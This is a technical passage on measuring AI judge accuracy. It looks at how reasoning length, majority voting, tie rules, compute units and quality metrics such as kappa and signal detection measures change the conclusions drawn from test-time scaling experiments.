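A judge's long deliberations can be less accurate than its short ones even when the extra thinking helps. Suppose a judge assesses one item many times. In 70 percent of runs it understands the item immediately, thinks for 2,000 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent it gets confused, thinks for 5,000 tokens and is right 40 percent of the time. If stopping the confused runs at 2,000 tokens would reduce their accuracy to 30 percent, a cap at that length would lower the judge's overall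 accuracy from 68 to 65 percent. An operator could still use length as a warning sign, for example by sending the longest deliberations to a human reviewer.

### What makes some attempts longer?

There is some evidence that models write longer responses when their reasoning has gone wrong. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less accurate, even among responses to the same problem. Its case analysis traced the extra length to critical mistakes early in the response, such as following a wrong solution path, from which the model was unlikely to recover.

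*Thoughtology* suggests two explanations for why R1's long reasoning chains end in wrong answers. R1 may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, in which case the error causes the length. Or it may find the right answer, wrongly decide that it is mistaken, and replace it, so that the additional thinking causes the error. Ranking chains by length can't distinguish these cases, and *Thoughtology* says its results shouldn't count as evidence against giving models more compute.

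Feng and colleagues tried to test directly whether longer deliberation causes errors. They generated 64 answers to each question and selected the shortest, which improved accuracy for most models. They describe this as causal evidence, but selecting among finished deliberations doesn't change the length of any of them. The improvement would also appear if confusion caused both the long deliberations and the wrong answers.

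In a second, more informative test, they took 240 deliberations that had ended in wrong answers to mathematics problems, deleted a line of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned, and let the model continue from the text before it. R1's success rate was 9.7 percent when it continued from text that included the last abandoned attempt, and 23.8 percent when that attempt was deleted. For gpt-oss-120b, the deletion raised the rate from 16.5 to 27.3 percent.

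So failed attempts left in the text can mislead a model, which is one way longer thinking could cause errors. However, the experiment tested the effect of failed attempts, not of length in general. All of the deliberations had also ended in wrong answers, so deleting other parts might have helped too.

### Comparing by assigned budget

The cleanest design is to assign each item a budget at random, or run every item at every budget, and compare accuracy by assigned budget. Apart from chance, hard items and runs that would have gone wrong early are then equally common at every budget, so neither can explain a difference in accuracy.

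The experimenter has to compare verdicts by the budget the judge was assigned, even when the judge doesn't use all of it. Grouping them by the number of tokens the judge wrote will again put disproportionately many hard items and confused runs in the long group. Medical researchers likewise compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some didn't take it.

This design measures the effect of the budget as the experimenter imposed it, including any effect of interrupting the judge or changing its instructions. If the budget affects accuracy only through the number of tokens, an average effect per token follows from two budgets b₁ and b₂:

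effect per token = [A(b₂) − A(b₁)] / [T(b₂) − T(b₁)]

Here A is accuracy and T is the average number of tokens used. In the example with easy and hard items, always deliberating at length adds 5 points of accuracy and 1,700 tokens, or about 2.9 points per thousand tokens.

An experiment that compares assigned effort levels can still depend on observed length through its training data. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) prompted the model QwQ-32B-Preview to solve problems at low, medium and high effort. The lengths of its responses didn't match the requested effort well, so they reordered each problem's three responses by actual length. They then trained two other models to imitate the shortest response at low effort and the longest at high effort.

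When the team tested these models at each effort setting, low effort worked best on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, while medium and high effort were more useful on harder problems. All the training responses reached the right answer, but the longer ones contained more rounds of reasoning with errors. Yang and colleagues think learning from these errors harmed the models. High effort may therefore have done worse on easy problems because the models had learned to imitate long, faulty reasoning, and a model trained differently might not show the same decline.

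### Three designs on one benchmark

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to the science questions in GPQA in all three ways, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Their main subject was how inconsistent the models' errors are, but they also report accuracy:

- When they sorted questions by the average length of the reasoning, accuracy fell as length increased.
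- When they split the answers to each question at the median length, accuracy was similar in the two halves.
- When they raised the reasoning budget, accuracy rose.

The third result shows that these models did better with larger budgets, so the first result alone is not enough to conclude that their reasoning is too long. Hägele and colleagues note that sorting questions by reasoning length implicitly sorts them by difficulty.

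The small difference in the second result is compatible with the large ones Hassid and colleagues found. They compared the shortest and longest of 20 answers, whereas splitting at the median puts many answers of ordinary length in each group. The two teams also tested different models.

Summaries of the field can obscure the difference between observing reasoning length and manipulating it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, says that research consistently finds accuracy rising with reasoning length and then falling. It cites, among other works, *Thoughtology*, which sorted deliberations by observed length, and the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, which forced models to continue. These two designs can produce similar curves for different reasons.

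### When more thinking does harm

Models assigned a larger thinking budget aren't always more accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models might do worse as they thought for longer, and tested models on them in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they requested different amounts of thinking with a token budget and phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in effort settings. They ran each condition three times and compared accuracy across the requested budgets. In the "natural" setup, they didn't mention a budget. They sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length, and averaged the accuracy at each rank across questions.

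In one task, the model is told that the user has, for example, an apple and an orange, and has to say how many fruits there are. The prompt also contains irrelevant mathematical statements, but the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90 percent with longer thinking in both setups. Because accuracy also fell in the controlled setup, the decline can't be entirely due to differences in difficulty or to confused runs being longer. A request to think harder might still have led the model to look for a complication that wasn't there.

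On other tasks the two setups gave different results. In logic puzzles that require keeping track of many clues, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered as the requested budget grew, but in the natural setup it fell consistently as the reasoning got longer. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to think. Another possibility is that confused attempts run longer, so ranking by length groups them at the long end. The transcripts fit this explanation. In the shortest ones, the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest it often tested hypotheses excessively and second-guessed its own deductions.

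R1's results on the counting task differed even more between the two setups. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent as its reasoning got longer in the natural setup, but showed no such fall in the controlled one. Confused attempts running longer could explain this too. But R1 doesn't reliably follow requested budgets, so the controlled setup may not have changed the length of its reasoning enough to reveal an effect.

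*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and *Thoughtology* study models that solve problems, not models that judge. Most of the first paper's tasks are synthetic, and its models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they thought for longer.

### The evidence on judges

Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for AI judges, which would rank repeated verdicts on one item by length. The results from problem solving are a good reason to distrust pooled data on judges, but they can't show how much of any decline in a judge's accuracy is due to length itself.

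A judge may deliberate longest over two responses of nearly equal quality, and human raters are likely to disagree about such pairs. If the reference labels for these pairs are less reliable, pooled data will also show more apparent errors after long deliberations, even when the judge is right. Comparing accuracy across assigned budgets avoids this problem because the same unreliable labels are used at every budget.

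The closest experiment on judges is *SLMJury*, which compared assigned limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens on the same items. Of the 13 judges tested at both limits, 8 were more accurate on mathematics with the shorter limit, and 8 were more accurate on general reasoning with the longer one. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4 percent at the shorter limit to 94.6 percent at the longer one.

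Differences in difficulty can't explain these results, but the different instructions at the two limits might. The judges also received the correct answer with each item, so in mathematics they often only had to compare two final answers, which may be why more thinking helped so little.

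## How is one long deliberation compared with many short ones?

Token limits and effort settings change the length of a single deliberation. Parallel scaling instead splits the same number of thinking tokens across several deliberations, for example eight of 500 tokens rather than one of 4,000. To compare the two options, we need a unit of compute in which they use equal amounts and an estimate of how much accuracy the repeated verdicts add.

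### Equal in which unit?

The judge in the first worked example compares pairs of long reports and reads 6,000 input tokens per pair. One deliberation of 4,000 tokens and eight of 500 use the same number of thinking tokens. But the judge reads both reports in every call, so eight calls process 52,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 for a single call. At the prices in that example, judging 1,000 pairs costs $26 with one call per pair and $68 with eight.

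Providers can make rereading cheaper. With caching, the provider stores the model's processed form of the input, and later calls that begin with the same text reuse it. Some interfaces also return several outputs from one request and charge for the input once. If the provider charges for the reports only once, the eight short deliberations also cost $26. If the experimenter swaps the order of the reports on half of the calls to cancel out any preference for the first position, the provider must process them once in each order, and the cost rises to $32.

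Rereading matters more as inputs get longer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on research reports that averaged 7,100 tokens and on records of coding agents' work that averaged 49,400. Without caching, nine votes on a coding record of average length would mean reading about 445,000 tokens.

Running the eight calls at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, the thinking takes 5 seconds instead of 40.

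Each common unit of compute leaves something out:

| Unit | When it misleads |
|---|---|
| Number of calls | A 500-token deliberation counts the same as a 4,000-token one |
| Thinking tokens | The input counts for nothing, and neither does reasoning that the judge writes in its answer |
| All output tokens | The input still counts for nothing, even when the judge reads far more than it writes |
| Input plus output tokens | An input token counts the same as an output token, which usually costs several times as much |
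| Parameters × tokens | It approximates arithmetic only, and experimenters often leave out the input |
| Price | It changes with the provider, the time of day and discounts |
| Elapsed time | It depends on how many calls run at once and how busy the machines are |

Multiplying parameters by tokens lets an experimenter compare judges of different sizes, since a larger model does more arithmetic per token. But this measure leaves out memory access, which *Kinetics* (2025) identifies as a critical bottleneck in current systems that earlier studies of test-time scaling largely overlook. To write each new token, the hardware has to fetch the stored form of all the text before it, so the last tokens of a long deliberation require more memory access than the first.

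Price includes all of this, but a price change can alter the conclusion even when the models stay the same. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash write three answers to each of 60 mathematics problems and then pick one. It got 52 right at $0.176 per problem, at DeepSeek's peak rate. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, got 57 right at $0.103 per problem. At half the peak rate, the Flash method would cost $0.088 per problem, which is less than Opus.

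### What more votes can fix

Suppose a judge gives one of two verdicts and is right with probability q each time it assesses a particular item. If its verdicts are independent, the majority of an odd number k of votes is right with probability

P(k, q) = Σ C(k, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

Here j is the number of correct votes and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. For three votes, the formula reduces to 3q² − 2q³. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) defines the voting curve as the average of this probability over all items.

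The shape of the curve depends on how q varies between items. For example, judges A and B might both be right 90 percent of the time on half of the items. On the other half, A might be right 50 percent of the time and B 40 percent.

| Votes per item | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| Limit with unlimited votes | 75.0% | 50.0% |

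As votes accumulate, the majority settles on whichever verdict the judge gives most often for that item. Judge A approaches 100 percent on the first half and stays at 50 percent on the second, so its overall accuracy never passes 75 percent. Judge B's majority becomes reliably wrong on the second half, so its overall accuracy rises and then falls, even though the individual deliberations get no longer or worse. In general, accuracy approaches the share of items with q above one half, plus half the share with q exactly one half.

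We therefore can't tell from average accuracy alone whether eight short deliberations will beat one long one. In the example with the long reports, the judge is right 82 percent of the time with 4,000 thinking tokens and 73 percent with 500. If the short verdicts are right 73 percent of the time on every item, a majority vote of eight, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right 91 percent of the time and beats the long deliberation. If they are always right on 73 percent of the items and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves accuracy at 73 percent and the long deliberation wins.

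Peng and colleagues found that voting made real judges more reliable, with diminishing returns. The formula predicts this pattern for items that a judge gets right more often than not.

*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) used a judge to decide whether transcripts had the same meaning. Three rounds of voting raised the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.8543 to 0.8628, but the correlation was lower with five rounds than with three. The drop could come from items the judge usually gets wrong, or from chance.

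Voting can also help a judge that already deliberates at length. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo and colleagues took 16 votes from each of their trained judges on RewardBench. Accuracy rose from 82.2 to 84.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 91.2 to 91.9 percent for the 32-billion-parameter judge. Each deliberation was full length, so the experiment measures the gain from using 16 times the compute and doesn't test splitting a fixed amount into 16 shorter deliberations.

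A direct comparison would hold the total number of tokens fixed, for example by comparing one deliberation of 4,000 tokens with two of 2,000, four of 1,000 and eight of 500. It would also have to avoid the interruption problem described earlier, because cutting the short deliberations off at 500 tokens would make voting look worse than it is.

### Estimating the curve from one pool of verdicts

An experimenter doesn't need to run the judge afresh for each number of votes. The usual method is to collect a larger pool of m verdicts on each item, draw random subsets of k verdicts from it, and score the majority of each subset. When c of the m verdicts are right, the share of odd-sized subsets with a correct majority is

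Σ C(c, j) · C(m − c, k − j) / C(m, k), again summed over every j greater than k/2

Suppose five of eight verdicts on an item are right. The estimated accuracy on that item is 62.5 percent for one vote, 71.4 percent for three, 82.1 percent for five and 100 percent for seven. The last figure is 100 percent because any seven verdicts from this pool include at least four of the five correct ones, but seven fresh votes could still produce a wrong majority. When the number of votes is close to the pool size, each item provides little more information than a single success or failure. The average over many items is still unbiased but noisy, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest number of votes on the curve.

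Studies need to state how they settle tied votes. If a coin toss settles them, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it, as Liu proves for verdicts with two options. An eighth vote then adds compute but no accuracy. If ties count as errors, accuracy falls with each even-numbered vote and rises with the next. Under this rule, a judge that is right 70 percent of the time on an item scores 70 percent with one vote, 49 percent with two and 78 percent with three.

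We can learn something about the rest of the curve from only two verdicts per item. Liu shows that three votes are guaranteed to improve accuracy if pairs with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Judge A meets this condition (34 percent against 13). Judge B doesn't (33 percent against 18.5), although three votes still improve its accuracy slightly.

For judge A, the two-verdict results imply that accuracy with three votes is between 72.3 and 78.7 percent, but accuracy with unlimited votes could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. A voting curve that covers only a few votes is therefore a poor basis for predicting accuracy with many more.

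Majority voting also ignores the margin, so a vote of five to three gives the same verdict as a vote of eight to none. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* uses a small set of labeled examples to learn what each pattern of votes implies, including how often the judge declares a tie. If a judge declares ties too rarely, for instance, the method could learn to treat a narrow split as a tie. The method was more reliable than standard voting on machine translation and reward-model benchmarks. A curve of accuracy against the number of votes therefore also depends on the rule that combines the votes.

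### Averaging scores

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested repeated scoring on 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives the judge four responses to each request, one of them correct. The judge wrote a short explanation for each response and scored it from 1 to 10, and the response with the highest mean score was taken as the judge's choice. They switched reasoning off, so each score came from a very short deliberation.

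| Judge | One score | Two scores | Three scores | Five scores | Eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Most of the gain came by the third score. Unlike a second vote, a second score helped all three judges, because the mean of two scores can separate responses that tie on a single whole-number score.

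Eight scores from GPT-5.4 cost only 5.0 times as much as one because each request returned all eight and the provider charged for the input once. If I is the input cost and O is the cost of writing one score, then (I + 8O) / (I + O) = 5, so the input makes up three sevenths of the cost of a single score. By the same formula, three scores cost about 2.1 times as much as one. If the provider had charged for the input with every score, the curve of accuracy against price would have stretched further along the price axis.

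Part of the 9.8-point gain for GPT-5.4 comes from how Lail and Markham scored ties. They counted an item as correct only when the correct response was the sole winner. Ties fell from 20.4 percent of items with one score to 4.5 percent with eight. That drop is larger than the gain in accuracy, so the share of items on which a wrong response won outright must have risen, from 7.9 to 14.0 percent.

If ties had instead been broken at random, and every tie was between the correct response and one other, accuracy would have been 81.9 percent with one score and 83.8 percent with eight, a gain of less than 2 points. The gain would probably be larger in practice, because some ties probably involved more responses or left out the correct one, and breaking those at random would have helped the single score less. Still, the size of the improvement depends heavily on how ties are penalized.

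It may be possible to break ties with less compute by using the probabilities a model assigns to each possible score before it outputs one. The average score weighted by these probabilities takes only one call and is rarely a whole number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average usually worked better than the most probable score. But if the judge deliberates first, the probabilities reflect that one deliberation, so the average can't correct a mistake in it the way repeated deliberations can.

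A small judge that scores many times can also compete with a large judge that scores once. Eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2 percent at 1.2 times the cost of one score from GPT-5.4, which reached 71.7 percent. Lail and Markham note that reasoning might have the same effect as averaging, at a higher cost per call. They kept reasoning off throughout, so their experiment can't show whether one long deliberation would have been more accurate than eight short ones.

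### Voting on the whole or judging each step

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares voting with judging a solution one step at a time, using the same number of calls for both. The comparison uses ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions that 12 models wrote for mathematics problems. Human annotators marked the first step with an error in each solution, or recorded that there was none. The average solution has 7.56 steps.

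The team prompted reasoning models to find the first error, without training them for the job, and used four schemes:

- **One pass:** the judge reads the whole solution, deliberates once and names the first faulty step, if any.
- **Eight votes:** the judge does this eight times, and the most common answer wins.
- **Step by step:** the judge assesses each step in a separate call, with the problem and the earlier steps in view. The earliest step it rejects is its answer.
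- **Both:** the judge assesses each step several times and takes a majority vote on each.

The results are average F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms:

| Judge | One pass | Eight votes | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
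| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Step-by-step judging beat eight votes for all four judges, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Kim and colleagues treat the two schemes as similar in compute because step-by-step judging averages 7.56 calls, which is close to eight, but similar numbers of calls can use different numbers of tokens. For a solution with eight equal steps, the voting judge reads the whole solution eight times. The step-by-step judge reads one step, then two, and so on up to eight, which adds up to 4.5 times the length of the solution. Either scheme may involve more thinking, since a single step contains less to check but may be checked more closely.

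Average F1 rises from left to right in every row of the table, which supports the claim that these judges did better with more calls, and that the way they used the calls mattered too. The table doesn't establish the paper's main claim, that performance rises monotonically with the number of reasoning tokens, because the experiment didn't set that number. It changed the number of calls and, in the last two schemes, the question the judge had to answer.

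Even that claim doesn't hold on every part of the benchmark. On the grade-school problems from GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 83.9 with one pass. It did worse with about eight calls, scoring 82.2 with eight votes and 80.3 step by step, but it scored 86.6 with both methods combined.

False alarms could explain this pattern. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly rejects 3 percent of sound steps passes a correct ten-step solution only 74 percent of the time. Taking three votes on each step would cut wrong rejections to about 0.3 percent of sound steps and raise the pass rate for the whole solution to 97 percent. Voting would be especially useful when the judgment is split into steps, because each extra step is another chance for a random error. But with eight votes on each step, the combined scheme takes about 60 calls per solution, so some of its advantage comes from using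 much more compute.

Splitting the evaluation can help even without long reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which wasn't trained to deliberate at length, scored 45.0 when judging in one pass and 60.0 when judging step by step.

### More candidates or better judging

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether compute is better used to generate more answers or to judge fewer answers more carefully. Three models each wrote 64 answers to problems from seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. A judge then picked one answer per problem, and the researchers measured how often the chosen answer was right.

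The study compared reasoning judges with direct evaluators, which are models trained to output a score without writing any reasoning. Direct evaluators need little compute, so they chose among all 64 answers, while the reasoning judges chose among eight. A single answer, with no judge choosing, was right 38.2 percent of the time.

| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, direct | 44.8% | 45.4% |
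| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, direct | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whole answer | 51.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, step by step | 50.3% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both scores combined | 52.0% | not tested |

According to the paper's introduction, reasoning judges with eight answers beat direct evaluators with 64 by 4.30 to 6.63 percent. However, the best reasoning judge beat the strongest direct evaluator by only 1.4 percentage points, and the step-by-step version on its own did slightly worse than that evaluator.

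This experiment also suggests that more judging isn't always better. The step-by-step judge made about ten calls per answer and the whole-answer judge made one, yet the whole-answer judge chose correct answers more often. The opposite result on ProcessBench is consistent with this, because that benchmark scores judges on locating errors. In this experiment the judge only has to pick a correct answer, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach one.

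Adding candidates can lower accuracy when the judge is weak, because each one gives the judge another chance to overrate a wrong answer. With one direct evaluator, a Llama-based model from RLHFlow, accuracy was 38.2 percent for a single answer, 40.2 percent with two candidates and 35.5 percent with 64.

### Checking the compute formula

To put generation and judging on one axis, Kim and colleagues multiply each model's parameters by its tokens. In their worked example, a model with 70 billion parameters writes eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a judge with 7 billion parameters writes 3,000 tokens about each answer:

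8 × (70 × 10⁹ × 1,000 + 7 × 10⁹ × 3,000) = 8 × (9.1 × 10¹³) = 7.28 × 10¹⁴

The paper gives the result as 7.28 × 10¹⁷, which is a thousand times too large. This error is in the example's arithmetic and doesn't by itself cast doubt on the accuracy results.

The example counts only the tokens that models write. This omission matters more with a direct evaluator, which writes none, so its compute would count as zero. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model generates the answers, again with 1,000 tokens each. One option is to generate eight answers and have a 32-billion-parameter judge write 3,000 tokens about each. The other is to generate 64 and have a 72-billion-parameter direct evaluator read them.

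| Tokens counted | 8 answers, reasoning judge | 64 answers, direct evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Written only | 8.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Written and read by the judge | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The reasoning judge uses 1.8 times as many tokens as the other method if we count only the tokens written, but the other method uses 4.7 times as many if we also count the answers that each judge reads. This choice could determine which method looks better on a chart of accuracy against compute.

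### Knockout and round robin

A judge that compares two answers at a time needs a schedule of comparisons to choose among more than two. In a knockout tournament, the winner of each pair advances to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so n answers take n − 1 comparisons. In a round robin, every answer is compared with every other, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Eight answers therefore take 7 comparisons in a knockout and 28 in a round robin, while 64 answers take 63 and 2,016.

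Guo and colleagues tried both schedules with eight answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark. They also ran each schedule with eight votes per comparison, which multiplies the number of judge calls by eight.

| Schedule | Judge calls per problem | 7-billion judge | 32-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one verdict per pair | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin, one verdict per pair | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
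| Knockout, eight votes per pair | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight votes per pair | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

The most common of the eight answers, chosen without any judge, was right 86.8 percent of the time. A perfect judge would have reached 91.7 percent, since none of the eight answers was right on the remaining problems. The first seven calls to the larger judge raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the most common answer, and the next 217 calls added only 0.5 points.

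A good answer can lose one comparison in a round robin and still finish first, whereas a single loss in a knockout eliminates it. A round robin can also finish sooner, even though it uses more comparisons. With eight candidates, all 28 comparisons can run at once, while a knockout needs three rounds in sequence. Guo and colleagues recommend neither schedule for every purpose, and note that the knockout is only slightly less accurate and needs far fewer comparisons.

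### Charging for the judge

When a judge selects among answers, its calls use compute too, but many studies don't count them, which makes methods that rely on heavy judging look more efficient than they are. Yang and colleagues list 11 earlier comparisons of ways to use test-time compute. Two count the judge's calls in the same budget as generation, five don't, and the other four make no judge calls. The units of the budget also vary, between samples, calls, tokens, arithmetic operations and dollars.

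In their own experiment, they measured the cost of every call in dollars. Five low-cost models each wrote three answers to a problem and then judged which was best. On mathematics, judging gave a correct final answer for 186 of 292 sets of answers, with the first available answer used whenever a judgment failed. Taking the most common answer gave 182 and cost 12 to 21 percent less. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

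On programming problems, selecting programs by running them on the public examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 for the judge, and cost 12 to 49 percent less. Most of the judge's deficit came from calls that returned no usable choice. Using the first available program in those cases raised its total to 437 at no extra cost. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a judge with a cheaper selection rule on the same candidates. A study that compared the judge only with a single unselected answer and ignored the cost of its calls could credit it with gains that a simple vote or a few test runs would have achieved for less.

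## Which measure of judge quality should the curve show?

The choice of quality measure can change which of two judges comes out ahead. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, judging step by step was better than judging whole solutions at locating errors, but slightly worse at picking a correct answer.

The table lists the common measures. For pass/fail verdicts, one verdict counts as "positive", such as "fail" for a judge that looks for errors. TP is the number of correct positive verdicts, FP is the number of incorrect positive verdicts, and FN is the number of positive items the judge missed.

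| Measure | Formula | What a rise means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts / all verdicts | The judge matches more labels |
| Pairwise accuracy | Pairs in which the judge prefers the better response / all pairs | The judge picks the better of two responses more often (guessing gives 50%) |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | A larger share of its positive verdicts are right |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | It catches a larger share of the positive items |
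| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The harmonic mean of precision and recall is higher |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Agreement exceeds chance by a wider margin |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Scores are closer to the labels, with large misses counting most |
| Kendall's tau | (C − D) / all pairs | The judge's ranking is closer to the reference ranking |
| Best-of-N selection | Items on which the chosen answer is right / all items | The judge chooses correct answers more often |

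In Cohen's kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge gave the same mix of verdicts at random. In weighted kappa, Dₒ is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the label for the same answer, and Dₑ is the average squared gap between every score and every label. In Kendall's tau, C is the number of pairs of answers that have the same order in the judge's scores and the labels, and D is the number that have opposite orders.

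### Level accuracy, rising kappa

Suppose a benchmark has 100 answers, of which 20 are good and 80 are flawed. With thinking off, the judge fails everything. With more thinking it starts to pass some answers:

| | Thinking off | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Good answers failed | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Flawed answers passed | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Flawed answers failed | 80 | 72 | 64 |
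| **Accuracy** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| **F1, with "pass" as positive** | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| **F1, with "fail" as positive** | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

With long thinking, the judge passes 32 percent of the answers. Random verdicts in that proportion would agree with the labels 60.8 percent of the time (0.32 × 0.2 + 0.68 × 0.8), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.608) / (1 − 0.608) = 0.49. The judge that fails everything has a kappa of zero because its 80 percent agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

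This judge's accuracy curve would be flat, although the judge has gone from ignoring the answers to recognizing most of the good ones. F1 either rises steeply or falls slightly, depending on which verdict counts as positive, so a study that reports F1 has to specify the positive verdict.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and flawed answers. If half of the answers were good, the long-thinking judge would still pass 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would still be 80 percent, but its kappa would be 0.60. Kappas from benchmarks with different mixes therefore aren't directly comparable.

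When verdicts are scores, exact agreement treats small and large misses the same. Suppose ten answers have reference scores of 0 to 9, one of each. With a small compute budget, a judge gets six scores exactly right but gives the answers labeled 0, 1, 8 and 9 scores of 5, 6, 3 and 4. With a larger budget, it gets only four exactly right and misses the other six by one point. Exact agreement falls from 60 to 40 percent, while quadratic-weighted kappa rises from 0.05 to about 0.96. Krippendorff's alpha, which Liu and colleagues used for scores from 0 to 9, can also account for the size of a miss.

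### What a correlation leaves out

Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho (the correlation between two sets of ranks) depend only on the order of the scores, not on how high or low they are. If a judge starts scoring every answer two points lower, its rank correlation stays the same, even though far fewer answers would reach a fixed pass mark.

The result also depends on which answers the experimenter ranks together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The ordinary correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average score. Much of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same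 prompt.

If extra thinking mainly helped a judge recognize difficult prompts, the overall correlation could rise even if the judge got no better at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt and then averaging avoids this problem.

### Stricter or more discerning?

More thinking can change how much evidence a judge needs before it fails an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other models' work, uses signal detection theory to separate this threshold from the judge's ability to tell good work from bad. Let H be the share of flawed answers that the judge fails, and F the share of sound answers that it fails. The standard formulas are

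d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the judge is better at telling good answers from bad ones. The criterion, c, is higher when the judge needs more evidence before it fails an answer.

Suppose half of the answers are flawed, and a judge fails 84 percent of the flawed ones and 16 percent of the sound ones. After more thinking, it fails 69 percent and 7 percent. Precision on "fail" verdicts rises from 84 to 91 percent, while recall falls from 84 to 69 percent and accuracy from 84 to 81 percent. But d′ is about 2 in both cases, so the judge has only raised its threshold for failing an answer.

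A precision-recall curve can reveal this. The judge has to give each answer a graded score, such as its probability of being flawed. The experimenter then tries many thresholds for failing an answer and plots precision against recall at each. The table gives three points on the curve for the judge in the example and for one with better discrimination (d′ = 2.5):

| Recall | Precision, d′ = 2 | Precision, d′ = 2.5 |
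|---|---|---|
| 93% | 75% | 85% |
| 84% | 84% | 93% |
| 69% | 91% | 97% |

If extra thinking only changes the judge's threshold, its results move up or down the middle column. If extra thinking improves the judge's discrimination, precision is higher at the same recall, as in the right-hand column.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing judges with thinking on and off on two measures. The judges labeled text as safe or unsafe, and the probability they gave to "unsafe" was the score. The first measure was accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5. The second was AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold because it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

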